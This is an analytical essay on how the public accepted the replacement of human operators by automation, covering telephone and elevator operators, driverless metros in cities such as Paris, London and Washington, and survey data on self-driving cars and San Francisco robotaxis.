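Automation replaced telephone operators even more slowly than elevator operators. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual switchboards in 1978, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone operators the elimination of a job* (2024). *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay to the company's organisation and the economics of switching, rather than to callers' feelings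 about operators. Operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business, so AT&T had to reorganise before it could automate. Automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets at first, and it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew.

AT&T converted its network to mechanical switching city by city, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare cities that changed at different times. Over half of the network was converted between 1920 and 1940, which eliminated most operator jobs for young women. Later groups of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that the existing operators were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Operators therefore had good reason to resist automation, regardless of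 what callers wanted.

The number of people in a job is a poor measure of whether the public still wants people to do it. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 190,000 telephone operators in 1920, 249,000 in 1930 and 214,000 in 1940, but 420,000 in 1970. The later growth probably came from long-distance calls and from switchboards in offices and hotels.

Ordinary callers left few records of what they thought of dialling, but the US Senate recorded its objections. In May 1930 it passed a resolution ordering the removal of dial telephones from its offices. The complaint was about the effort of having to do the operator's work themselves, not about safety or trust. Some senators preferred dialling, and the telephone company eventually supplied telephones that worked with or without it. Senators had influence over their telephone service that most callers lacked, since a household could not keep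 a manual exchange that AT&T had decided to replace.

### What the histories leave out

These records show clearly what came first and who made the decisions. Building owners removed elevator operators, and AT&T removed telephone operators, after automatic equipment had become practical and would save money. A change in public opinion may have made those decisions easier, but neither decision required one.

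The evidence about passengers is much weaker. Gray describes people walking out of elevators but does not say how many did so or whether they came back the next day. Advertisements show what Otis thought would sell elevators, but a picture of a child pressing a button could have been meant to calm a frightened buyer or to show that the machine was easy to use. Newspapers were also more likely to report complaints than uneventful rides.

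Opinion polling was well established in the United States by the 1940s, but these accounts cite no poll of elevator passengers. The installation of automatic elevators doesn't show whether most passengers in 1950 feared them, were indifferent to them or were tired of waiting for operators. Many had probably used a push-button elevator in an apartment building by then, so habit may have prepared them for automatic elevators at work. Testing this would require opinions recorded before their offices switched, both from people who had used push-button elevators and from people who had not.

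Another problem with Henn's claim that the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with automatic elevators is that it counts from 1900, when they suited only houses and small apartment buildings. For most of the next half-century, office workers had no practical automatic elevator to accept or refuse.

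## Driverless metros: how trains lost their drivers and what passengers said

Driverless metros are better documented than automatic elevators. Each line has an opening date, and passengers on a few lines rode with drivers first and without them later. But the public body that owns a line nearly always decides whether it has drivers, usually before the line opens, so the dates reflect owners' decisions more than passengers' wishes.

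### From Kobe to Tianjin

Kobe opened an unattended line in 1981 to link the city centre with an artificial island. Lille followed in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985. All three lines were new, so no drivers lost their jobs and passengers did not see drivers being removed. Vancouver employed attendants who moved between trains and stations, so its passengers still met staff.

Growth was slow for the next two decades and then sped up. The world figures below come from UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), except those for 2018, which come from UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020). The Chinese figures come from *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* by 毛 and 包 (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

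| Date | Area | Cities | Lines | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | World | 13 | Not given | 205 km |
| December 2018 | World | 42 | 64 | 1,026 km |
| December 2023 | World | 60 | About 116 (14% of 831) | 2,279 km |
| June 2026 | China only | 25 | 71 | 2,074 km, of which 1,925 km at GoA4 |

Even after this growth, trains on 89% of the world's metro length still carried a driver or an attendant in 2023. In China, fully automatic lines made up about 16% of urban rail in mid-2026. Tianjin, a city of more than 13 million people, opened its first GoA4 line only in late 2026.

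The world has roughly 3,300 km of driverless metro lines in 2026. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, which operates such lines, maps about 1,375 km outside China, and the Chinese count adds 1,925 km. The sum is uncertain because definitions vary. RATP Dev puts China at 1,000 km, about half the Chinese figure. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports a UITP count for 2023 that is almost 600 km lower than the table's.

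UITP's forecasts of automated metro growth have been both too low and too high. It once expected 2,200 km of automated lines by 2025, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, but networks worldwide passed that length two years early. In its report on 2018, UITP expected the length to triple by 2023 if projects kept to schedule, but the length slightly more than doubled.

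Owners mostly cite capacity and cost as their reasons for automating. An official of the Chinese metro association told Xinhua that automation shortens the gap between trains and frees staff for maintenance and safety work. Stéphane Maillet of the Paris region's transport authority told RATP Dev that the decision depends mainly on how complex a line is to run and how many people it must carry. Neither mentioned a change in what passengers wanted.

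Copenhagen's metro, which has never had drivers, carried 135 million passengers in 2025 on 43 km of track, according to Xinhua's *Singapore transport operator ComfortDelGro to operate Copenhagen Metro* (2026). That is about 3.1 million per kilometre, close to the 3.3 million calculated from UITP's 2023 figures for all European metros, so the lack of drivers doesn't appear to have kept many people away. Riyadh's six automatic lines carried over 200 million passengers in their first 16 months. That is far fewer per kilometre, but the network is new and most people there were used to driving.

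UITP's *Explore Public Transport Data from 53 Cities Worldwide* lists Copenhagen, Doha, Dubai, Sydney and Vancouver as the five cities with only automated metros. People there who don't want to ride an unattended metro can't take the metro at all.

### Four cities

The Docklands Light Railway opened in east London in 1987 with self-driving trains and an attendant on each one. The attendant closes the doors, checks tickets and can drive from a small panel if the automation fails. Most of the original stations had no staff, so the attendant was the only employee many passengers met. Because the railway was new, it had no drivers to displace, and unions had little to oppose.

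The Docklands Light Railway has always had attendants on its trains, and Cunningham (2024), in *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London*, notes that it still requires staff on board. Passenger numbers rose from about 7 million in the first year to more than 100 million a year before the pandemic, mostly because of extensions and the offices at Canary Wharf. This growth shows that people will ride in large numbers with no driver in a cab, but not whether they would have done so without the attendant.

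Paris is a better test of what happens when a metro removes its drivers, because Line 1 had run with them since 1900. Parisians had also been able to ride unattended trains since Line 14 opened in 1998. The public operator, RATP, expected opposition from Line 1's drivers and their unions. It opened talks years in advance, promised that nobody would be laid off, and moved drivers to other lines or into supervisory jobs. Workers installed platform doors at night so that trains could keep running by day.

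The first unattended trains entered service on Line 1 in November 2011, and the last trains with drivers left service in December 2012. For about 13 months, passengers could take either kind from the same platform. Counting the passengers who let an unattended train go and waited for one with a driver would have measured demand for drivers almost directly, since the wait was only a few minutes and the fare was the same.

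Line 1 remained one of the busiest in Paris after its conversion, but it had new trains, and most of its passengers had no equally good route. During the pension strikes of December 2019, Lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the metro shut down, and they became very crowded, which showed that those passengers preferred an unattended train to none. RATP has since converted Line 4 too, and its subsidiary RATP Dev reports that the line uses 15% less energy.

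Shanghai's Line 10 was equipped to run trains unattended when it opened in 2010, but it kept a driver in the cab. In September 2011 two of its trains collided, injuring more than 270 people. A power failure had disabled the signals, and staff were directing trains by telephone. Investigators blamed staff errors, so automatic driving was not at fault, but passengers may not have made that distinction.

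The operator nevertheless moved the line to driverless running from 2014. Its main precaution was to keep staff on the trains, though they no longer drove them. Organised resistance was never likely because Chinese law allows no independent trade unions, so the lack of protest is little evidence of what drivers or passengers thought. Passenger numbers on Line 10 grew, but so did the whole Shanghai network, which makes it impossible to isolate any effect of the change.

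Helsinki signed a contract with Siemens in 2008 to automate its existing metro and a new western extension. After years of delays and disputes over cost, it ended the project in 2015 because of technical and contractual trouble rather than a campaign by passengers. Finnish researchers had found that the city's drivers did many small jobs besides driving, such as making announcements, guiding passengers out and fixing minor faults, which a driverless metro would have had to assign to someone else.

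Helsinki's metro extension opened in 2017 with drivers still operating the trains. Planners had designed its stations for shorter trains because they expected automation to let trains run more often. Passenger numbers rose sharply after the opening, mainly because the line was longer and the city had rerouted buses to feed it. Helsinki is poor evidence that demand for drivers held up, although it is sometimes cited as an example of automation in retreat.

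### London Underground

The dispute over driverless trains on the London Underground has lasted more than a decade. Boris Johnson campaigned for them as mayor in 2012, and in 2014 the unions vowed to fight them over safety and jobs. During the pandemic, Johnson's national government made its funding for Transport for London (TfL) conditional on a study of driverless trains for the Piccadilly and Waterloo & City lines.

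According to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*, a leaked TfL document put the capital cost of converting the London Underground to GoA4 at more than £7 billion. Extra revenue and lower running costs would recover only part of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion. Talora's *Tfl rules out driverless Tube trains* reports that in 2022 TfL's departing commissioner, Andy Byford, told the London Assembly he saw no prospect of driverless trains "in the short and medium term". He thought the money would be better spent on finishing the upgrade of other lines.

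TfL abandoned the study in 2024. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, said conversion would cost billions of pounds per line, mostly for trains, platform doors and signals. Cunningham also cites the transport blogger IanVisits, who argues that London would probably still need staff on board and that modern signals already let trains run nearly as close together as they can. If that is right, London would pay for automation without getting its usual benefits of lower staff costs and more trains.

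The question may return whenever a Tube line needs new equipment. The leaked document also found that driverless trains would be reasonable value as part of a complete upgrade of a line and its trains, and RATP Dev similarly says that old trains or signals often prompt a conversion. Khan's stated reason was cost, and passengers' wishes had no visible part in the decision, so the fact that the Tube still has drivers does not prove that Londoners insist on them.

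### What passengers told surveys

In July 2014, 50 students and professors at a European rail summer school filled in a questionnaire about driverless trains. Thirteen of the 14 women (93%) and 26 of the 36 men (72%) thought such a train should have a mock driver's cab. These well-known percentages come from a small group with an unusual interest in railways.

About 64% of the group said they were not worried about using a driverless train, and 78% rated the technology good or very good. An empty cab cannot prevent an accident, so people who wanted one presumably wanted reassurance or a train that looked familiar. More than half the women also said that cheaper tickets, longer hours or more frequent trains would not make them prefer a driverless train. Men were split almost evenly on longer hours and more frequent trains. This is slight evidence that convenience would not change people's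 minds, at least before they have experienced it.

The Australian survey mentioned earlier, in which more than 60% wanted to keep the cab, covered 219 Sydney residents. It took place in June 2016, three years before the city opened its first driverless line. Researchers compared 96 people who used the city's existing trains at least monthly with people who did not.

| Question about driverless trains | Regular train users | Others |
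|---|---|---|
| A driver is "very important" | 43% | 71% |
| A driver is "important" | 28% | 13% |
| Worried about safety | 50% | 67% |
| Would use the new line | 50% yes, 35% unsure | 40% no, 46% unsure |

Regular train users were clearly less attached to drivers than other people were, but every train they had taken in Sydney had a driver, so experience of driverless trains there cannot explain the difference. It more likely reflects how people feel about trains in general, or the fact that people who dislike trains tend not to take them.

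Main lines raise different worries, because stations are further apart and help takes longer to arrive. Borsci and colleagues summarise two studies from 2023. In one, Morast and colleagues surveyed 530 unpaid volunteers in Germany online. Acceptability was highest among those aged 25 to 39, and occasional travellers were more willing than daily ones to accept high grades of automation. Daily travellers may be less willing because they have seen more breakdowns and know what staff do in them.

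Lemonnier and colleagues interviewed 30 people in France, who found trains with an attendant more acceptable than unattended ones. They associated unstaffed trains with feeling abandoned, especially if someone fell ill or threatened them. Many also distrusted remote supervisors, who might be busy with several trains or misunderstand what was happening. Their most common concern was job losses, so some demand for human operators may come from sympathy for the operators, which a perfect safety record would not remove.

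The European survey by Borsci and colleagues, which found only 7% in favour of GoA4, shows how much a question's wording affects the answers. When respondents chose a grade of automation, 46% picked one with a driver in the cab. When they were asked which train they would rather ride, with "any type of train" as an option, only 35% chose a human driver, 12% chose a driverless train and 53% had no preference. Some of those who picked a grade with a driver evidently did not feel strongly about having one.

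The respondents also rated the importance of different kinds of help on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave 3.95 to having someone on the train who could drive it if necessary, and 3.89 to having that person in the cab. They seem to have wanted a capable person on board without minding where that person sat. For information, they rated screens (3.95) about as highly as staff (3.88). Contact with a remote operator by phone or app scored 3.45, and robots on the train scored 2.77.

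Some respondents who strongly supported autonomous trains still preferred a human driver. Respondents from northern Europe were more supportive of introducing autonomous trains than those from the south, but they chose lower grades of automation. This regional comparison is weak because the northern group had only 40 people.

About a third of respondents preferred a driver both at the summer school in 2014 (34%) and in the European survey in 2025 (35%). These figures don't establish that preferences stayed the same over the 11 years, because the 2014 respondents studied or taught about railways, while those in 2025 came mostly from a paid panel. The published shares for 2014 also add up to 106%. Still, the comparison shows no sign of a rapid fall in the preference for a driver while the length of unattended metros more than tripled.

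Cogan and colleagues found that people in Germany who had used any autonomous vehicle were three times as likely as others to strongly support driverless trains. Riding may have increased their support, or people who like new technology may be more likely to try it. Riding probably doesn't explain why American drivers have grown more comfortable with automated trains, because few US cities have them.

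None of these surveys covered the same line both before and after it lost its drivers. Sydney was a good opportunity to do this, because the 2016 answers could serve as a baseline for the line that opened in 2019. It would be useful to ask the same people about safety and drivers again, and to ask whether they would wait five minutes for a train with staff. RATP Dev asserts that "acceptance has become expectation", but its study is based on interviews with more than 30 people in the industry, not passengers.

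### Closed tracks, platform doors and visible staff

Metros can do without drivers more easily because their trains run on their own track, usually in a tunnel or on a viaduct, away from cyclists and motorists who ignore red lights. The signalling system monitors the position of every train and keeps them apart. Much of the driver's remaining work is watching for people on the track and at the doors.

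Platform doors take over most of that work. A wall with sliding doors separates the platform from the track, so people cannot fall or jump in front of a train. The doors open only when a train has stopped in line with them. Passengers can see this protection, unlike the signalling, which they have to trust. Fitting the doors to an old line is expensive because platforms may be curved or too weak to hold them, and every train must have its doors in the same places.

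Unattended metros can run without platform doors, however. Vancouver's trains and Lyon's Line D, which opened with drivers in 1991 and became driverless a year later, use sensors to detect people on the track instead. Passengers kept riding in both cities, so platform doors may make an unattended metro safer without being what persuades people to use it. Many metros with drivers have also installed platform doors, so passengers don't necessarily associate them with automation.

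Staff elsewhere on the line may matter more. Control room staff can see into the trains, speak to passengers and send someone to the next station, which is usually a minute or two away. RATP Dev warns that incidents can escalate faster when passengers feel unattended, and recommends visible staff, especially soon after a line opens. Budapest kept an attendant on its Line 4 trains for the first year. RATP Dev also quotes Veronica Vanterpool, an American transit executive at the engineering firm AECOM, who says people in the US can feel insecure on driverless trains because nobody is physically present.

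People may also trust a metro because a public authority is responsible for it. Even in Copenhagen, where private companies run the metro under contract, the authority sets the terms and can replace the company, and voters can complain to it. A robotaxi, by contrast, shares the street with everyone else, may stop far from any staff, and has an owner who usually answers to investors. Acceptance of unattended metros is therefore a poor guide to how quickly people will accept robotaxis.

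Transport that is easier to automate has not always been automated sooner either. ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) reports that almost every American mass transit system still requires an operator on board, while robotaxis are spreading. Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that favours automation, points out that a train on fixed rails should be much easier to automate than a car. Honolulu has the country's largest driverless line, and Los Angeles is planning one under the Santa Monica Mountains.

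### After an accident

In an interview with RATP Dev, the psychosociologist Jean-François Révah argues that automated metros lead people to expect so much reliability that they find even rare incidents hard to accept. If he is right, we would expect a serious accident to bring drivers back, and some accidents have, at least for a time.

In October 1993 an automated train in Osaka failed to stop at its terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. The line runs unattended today. In June 2019 an unattended train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction from a terminus and also hit the buffers, injuring 14. Investigators traced the fault to a broken wire. The line reopened within days with drivers at the controls and returned to unattended running at the end of August, after engineers had changed the system so that the same failure would stop the train.

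Automation was less clearly the cause in Kuala Lumpur, where two trains collided on a driverless line in May 2021, injuring 213 people. One train was empty and driven by a person, and the other was running automatically with passengers on board. The line continued to run without drivers. In January 2022 a passenger in Shanghai died after becoming trapped at the platform doors of Line 15, which is also driverless.

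Washington's reaction lasted much longer, though its trains had always had an operator in the cab. The metro had used automatic driving since it opened in 1976. In 2009 two trains collided on the Red Line and nine people died. Federal investigators blamed poor maintenance of the automatic signalling that keeps trains apart. After the crash, the metro had its operators drive by hand until automatic driving returned to the Red Line in 2024 and the other lines in 2025.

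Randy Clarke, the head of Washington's metro, says the system it switched off did not cause the crash, and compares that system to cruise control. He told the Associated Press that the accident nevertheless "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years. The deaths surely explain some of the difference between Washington's 15 years and Yokohama's three months. Staffing may explain some of it too. Washington already had an operator on every train and could return to manual driving at little extra cost, whereas Yokohama had to find drivers for a line designed to run without them. Keeping operators on trains makes it easier to return to manual driving, whether or not passengers ask for it.

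The Washington Metro's board has backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion to upgrade the Red Line, including barriers between platforms and tracks. Trains could run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033, which would be 24 years after the 2009 crash.

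## National surveys of self-driving vehicles, 2016 to 2026

American pollsters began asking about self-driving cars before the public could hail one, and some have repeated the same questions for years. Only one of these series appears to show a long decline in fear, and most of that decline comes from more people saying they are unsure. In that series and in a separate index of consumer confidence, people grew warier leading up to 2023 and have become slightly less wary since.

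### Comfort by type of vehicle

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has the most careful series of surveys. Its respondents come from a panel recruited by randomly sampling telephone numbers and addresses, and households without internet access receive a connection or a device. Each year from 2019 to 2025, respondents first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. The foundation then excluded anyone who had no driving licence or still understood little about the subject, so confusion over terms is unlikely to explain much of the result.

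Drivers were most comfortable with automated trains. Their comfort with trains rose, while their comfort with automated taxis, buses and cars fell. All of these changes were statistically significant, although the foundation asked about private and rental cars only from 2020. The foundation suspects that the declines came from news coverage of robotaxis that crashed, passed stopped school buses or drove through police scenes, but it did not test this. A general loss of trust in machines would presumably have reduced comfort with trains as well.

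The question was about level 5 vehicles, but robotaxis work at level 4, which means they drive themselves only within set conditions. Some people who said they were uncomfortable might therefore accept a taxi that stays in one district. The wording cannot explain the fall, though, because it stayed the same.

Meanwhile, drivers became more favorable toward level 2, which still requires a person to supervise. More of them trusted it to prevent crashes, while trust in levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about a malfunction at level 2, compared with 81% at level 5.

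Most newer cars have level 2 features, so many drivers have probably used them. Habit may explain why drivers like these features more than they used to, but if so, it has not made them more comfortable with driverless cars.

### Drivers who answered twice

The answers of the 316 drivers who responded in both 2019–20 and 2024–25 moved from both ends of the scale towards level 2. These drivers may have concluded that some automation is good as long as a person supervises it. But the shift could also be regression to the mean, in which unusually extreme answers tend to be followed by more typical ones.

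Of the 49 drivers who chose level 5 in the first survey, 28 chose a lower level in the second. Of the 41 who chose level 5 in the second survey, 20 had chosen a lower level in the first. Of the 33 who chose level 0 in the first survey, 16 chose a higher level in the second, and of the 38 who chose level 0 in the second, 21 had chosen a higher level in the first. Drivers at either extreme in one survey tended to be nearer the middle in the other, whichever survey came first, which is the pattern random variation would produce.

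Random variation should not change the totals much, however, and some of them did change. These counts follow from the foundation's percentages.

| Preferred level | 2019–20 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (little or no automation) | 63 | 71 |
| 2 (the car steers, a person supervises) | 76 | 100 |
| 3 (a person takes over when asked) | 70 | 65 |
| 4 or 5 (the car needs no driver) | 107 | 80 |

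Between the two surveys, 54 drivers stopped preferring levels 4 and 5, and only 27 switched to them. If drivers were equally likely to switch either way, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The group preferring little or no automation grew slightly, so the net movement towards level 2 came from people who had wanted a car that drives itself. Regression to the mean can explain much of the movement away from the highest and lowest levels, but probably not this loss of interest in driverless cars.

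The 316 drivers were also about five years older by the second survey, and older drivers tend to prefer level 2. In the foundation's full national samples, the shares choosing levels 4 and 5 showed no significant trend. The change among the 316 drivers may therefore overstate how much preferences changed nationally.

### Fear of riding

AAA, which founded the foundation, runs a separate poll asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In an early round, 75% said they would be (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016), and a year later 78% did (Fortune, 2017). The share fell to 63% by the end of 2017, then rose to 73% the following spring, after fatal crashes (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018). It was 71% in the next survey (*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*).

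By 2022, only 55% of respondents were afraid of self-driving vehicles. The figure rose to 68% in 2023, according to CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, and was 66% in CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). My Central Oregon's *AAA* reports 61% for 2025.

| AAA poll | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car | Afraid, among those with an opinion |
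|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | – | – | – |
| Early 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% | 80% |
| Late 2017 | 63% | – | – | – |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | – | – | – |
| Early 2019 | 71% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 55% | About 30% | 15% | 79% |
| 2023 | 68% | About 23% | 9% | 88% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

The share of Americans afraid of self-driving vehicles fell by 17 points between early 2017 and 2025, but the share who trusted them also fell, from 19% to 13%. Both shares could fall because far more people said they were unsure. Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reported 4% unsure, compared with about a quarter in recent years.

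A change in how AAA conducts its survey may account for much of the shift from "afraid" to "unsure". AAA used to interview people by telephone, where an interviewer may record "unsure" only if someone volunteers it. It now uses a panel whose members mostly answer online, where "unsure" can appear as one of the choices. Among people who gave an opinion, 80% were afraid in 2017 and 82% in 2025. Some people may really have gone from afraid to unsure, which would be a modest softening, but the surveys are poor evidence that Americans have become comfortable with riding without a driver.

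The recent polls are easier to compare with each other because the share of unsure respondents has changed less. Kelley Blue Book gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for the 2025 poll of 888 adults. If the other recent polls were about as precise, the 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be chance, but the five-point fall between 2024 and 2025 could be.

### Confidence since 2021

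The market research company J.D. Power combines questions about self-driving vehicles into an index from 0 to 100. The questions cover people's comfort with riding in one, sharing the road with one and using automated public transport, and their interest in buying one. J.D. Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reported that the index had fallen from 42 in 2021 to 37 in 2023. It recovered to 39 in 2024 and was still 39 in April 2026. The index had six components in 2023 and seven in 2024, so the small recovery may not be real.

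In 2023, J.D. Power attributed the low confidence partly to the public's lack of knowledge. Boor, Rizk and colleagues (2024), in *Riding into the Future*, found that 43% of vehicle owners could pick the right definition of a fully automated vehicle, up from 38% a year earlier. By 2026 the figure was 58%, according to J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). It had risen by 20 points in three years while the confidence index rose by two, so knowing what the technology is does not seem to be enough to make people want it.

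Self-driving vehicles that carry goods have consistently been among those people are most comfortable with. This may be because people want a driver partly for help during the journey, which a parcel doesn't need. But it may also be because these vehicles put no passengers at risk in a crash.

YouGov began a more detailed series in September 2023, surveying members of its own online panel. The table combines the two strongest answers on each side, such as "very" and "somewhat" worried.

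| Share of US adult citizens | Sept. 2023 | Late 2024 | March 2025 | Sept. 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about driverless cars | 76% | 70% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Would feel unsafe as a passenger | 68% | 65% | 63% | 64% | 61% |
| Oppose driverless taxis in their town | 56% | 54% | 56% | 58% | 51% |
| Enthusiastic about driverless cars | – | 35% | 26% | 25% | 32% |
| Expect them to become widespread | – | 49% | 46% | 50% | 54% |
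| Would want to ride in one | – | 37% | 34% | 29% | 32% |

Each poll has a margin of error of three to four points, so a change of less than five or six points between two polls means little. In late 2024 YouGov reported that Americans were becoming more positive about driverless cars, but enthusiasm fell by nine points in the next four months. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) shows a partial recovery. The share who would feel unsafe as a passenger has changed more steadily, falling by seven points over the whole period to 61%.

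Some of YouGov's questions come closer to measuring demand for a human operator. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), 51% listed the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. That share hardly changed in later surveys, at 51% that September and 49% in May 2026. The share listing the loss of drivers' jobs was just as stable, at 59% or 60% each time.

Fewer people seem to want a driver for company. In all three polls, more people counted the lack of social interaction as an advantage (34% to 36%) than as a disadvantage (25% to 29%). A larger share, 45% to 52%, liked not having to tip.

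The 2023 poll also found that 79% supported requiring a human backup driver in driverless cars. That is more than the 56% who opposed driverless taxis in their own town, so some people must have been willing to allow the taxis as long as someone was there to take over.

AAA, J.D. Power and YouGov use different samples and questions, but each recorded less worry or more confidence after 2023. The recoveries were not large, and AAA and J.D. Power still found people warier in their latest polls than before the 2023 low.

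### Expecting driverless cars and wanting one

Gallup asked Americans about driverless cars in 2018 and repeated several of the questions in October 2025. James compares the answers in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*.

| Gallup question | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect driverless cars to be common within five years | 19% | 31% |
| Would own or lease a driverless car if they were widely available | 19% | 19% |
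| Would rather have a car they drive themselves | 75% | 73% |
| Roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars | 47% | 58% |
| Roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars | 28% | 19% |

More people now think driverless cars are coming soon, but the share who want one has not grown. In YouGov's surveys, the share expecting driverless cars to become widespread rose from 49% to 54% between late 2024 and May 2026, while the share wanting to ride in one fell from 37% to 32%. These changes are small enough to be partly chance, but interest in riding still clearly lags behind expectations.

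Answers to the two questions may not change together. Someone can read about robotaxi services opening in new cities and conclude that companies will keep adding them, whatever passengers think. Building owners did much the same with automatic elevators. But expectations could still affect demand later, if people stop defending an option they think is doomed.

Wanting to own a driverless car is an imperfect measure of demand for operators because many people enjoy driving. In Gallup's 2018 survey, only 11% of those who enjoyed driving a great deal said they would own a driverless car, compared with 36% of those who enjoyed it little or not at all. People who enjoy driving would still have that reason to drive even if driverless cars were perfectly safe. They may also be happy for a machine to replace a taxi driver.

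The safety question avoids most of that problem, and answers to it shifted sharply towards human drivers. Gallup's ownership question also had a fairly low starting point, because Gallup asked it in April 2018, about a month after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Willingness to own a self-driving car was no higher seven years later.

### Surveys in Europe

European surveys have tracked attitudes towards robots for longer than attitudes towards driverless cars. Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel (2019) analysed data from 27 countries in the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, and found that attitudes towards robots became less favourable between 2012 and 2017, especially towards robots at work. Industrial robots were not new by then, so general familiarity with the technology did not stop opinion from getting worse.

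In 2019, the Eurobarometer asked about 27,500 people how comfortable they would be in self-driving cars with different amounts of human supervision from outside the car. People tended to be less comfortable with less supervision, though the effect varied by country. This suggests that a remote supervisor would satisfy some of the people who want a driver. The results can't be used to extend the Eurobarometer's robot series because the questions were different.

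An earlier YouGov poll found that 73% of Britons would be uncomfortable as passengers in a self-driving car. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* also found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of the eight countries. The polls used different methods, so the identical figures may be a coincidence, but they show no sign of a large change.

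A wider comparison will be possible if the International Social Survey Programme repeats its 2024 questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that 57% of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most. Yet differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes towards driverless cars, robotic surgery and AI at work, so national culture seems to explain little about who wants a human operator.

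### Few respondents have ridden

Even in the United States, nearly everyone who answers these surveys is judging driverless cars without having ridden in one. Gallup found in October 2025 that 10% of adults had done so. Surveys in early 2026 gave lower figures. The Pew Research Center found 5% (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*), and the TBD National Center found about 7%. YouGov found 4% in May 2026.

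The share of people who have ever ridden in a driverless car almost certainly did not halve in a few months. The surveys reach different people, and respondents may disagree about what counts as driverless. In J.D. Power's 2023 survey, 22% of respondents named Tesla or its Autopilot system as a fully automated car that people could buy, although a driver has to supervise Autopilot.

Pew's survey of 5,119 adults found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. This result cannot show a trend, because Pew asked different questions in 2021. One was whether widespread use of driverless cars would be good or bad for society, and more people thought it would be bad than good.

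So few people have ridden in self-driving vehicles that their experience can barely affect the national figures. If 5% of adults have ridden in one, and riding made all of them go from uncomfortable to comfortable, the national figure would change by only five points. That is about the smallest change that two YouGov polls can reliably detect. Opinion in San Francisco could therefore change greatly while the national average barely changed.

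These series therefore mostly measure acceptability, which is how people judge something before they use it. They are useful for predicting whether voters will support operator requirements, since people who have never ridden in a self-driving vehicle can also vote. They are much less useful for predicting how many passengers will still want a driver after a year of riding without one. Riders report more comfort than other people, but they may have been more comfortable before their first ride.

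Surveying different people each time also hides much of the change in individual opinion. Of the AAA Foundation's 316 repeat respondents, 185 changed their preferred level of automation, but many of those changes cancelled out. The foundation surveys licensed drivers and J.D. Power surveys vehicle owners, so neither reveals much about people who cannot drive. Those people already depend on someone else to drive them, and their choice is between that person and a machine.

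## Riders and cities with robotaxis

Cities with robotaxis are a better test than national surveys of whether exposure changes minds. San Francisco has had robotaxis for longer than almost any other city, and support for them there rose 23 points between 2023 and 2025.

### San Francisco

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports the results of polls in September 2023 and July 2025 that asked San Francisco voters whether they supported letting "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles" carry passengers in the city.

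| Answer | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Neither | 6% | 4% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Overall, support rose from 44% to 67% and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The 2025 poll of 802 voters had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the change is far too large to be chance. GrowSF is an advocacy group and is openly enthusiastic about Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It titled its announcement *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). But any slant in the question would have affected both polls, so it can't easily explain the difference.

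The polls didn't follow the same voters over time, so they can't establish GrowSF's conclusion that the cars' performance won over their most vocal critics. Strong opponents may have become supporters, or they may have become mild opponents while mild opponents became supporters.

September 2023 was also a bad moment for robotaxis. State regulators had just let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides at all hours, and GrowSF notes that several incidents, particularly with Cruise's cars, had made residents sceptical. Cruise stopped its service the next month, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Some voters may have become more favourable because Cruise, which had the worse record, was gone, rather than because they had got used to driverless cars.

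National opposition to driverless taxis hardly changed in YouGov's surveys over the same period, while opposition in San Francisco fell by 22 points. The questions differ a little, but a change in national opinion cannot explain a fall that large. The cause was probably local, such as seeing the cars every day, Cruise's departure or better service from Waymo. Supporters most often gave safe driving as their reason.

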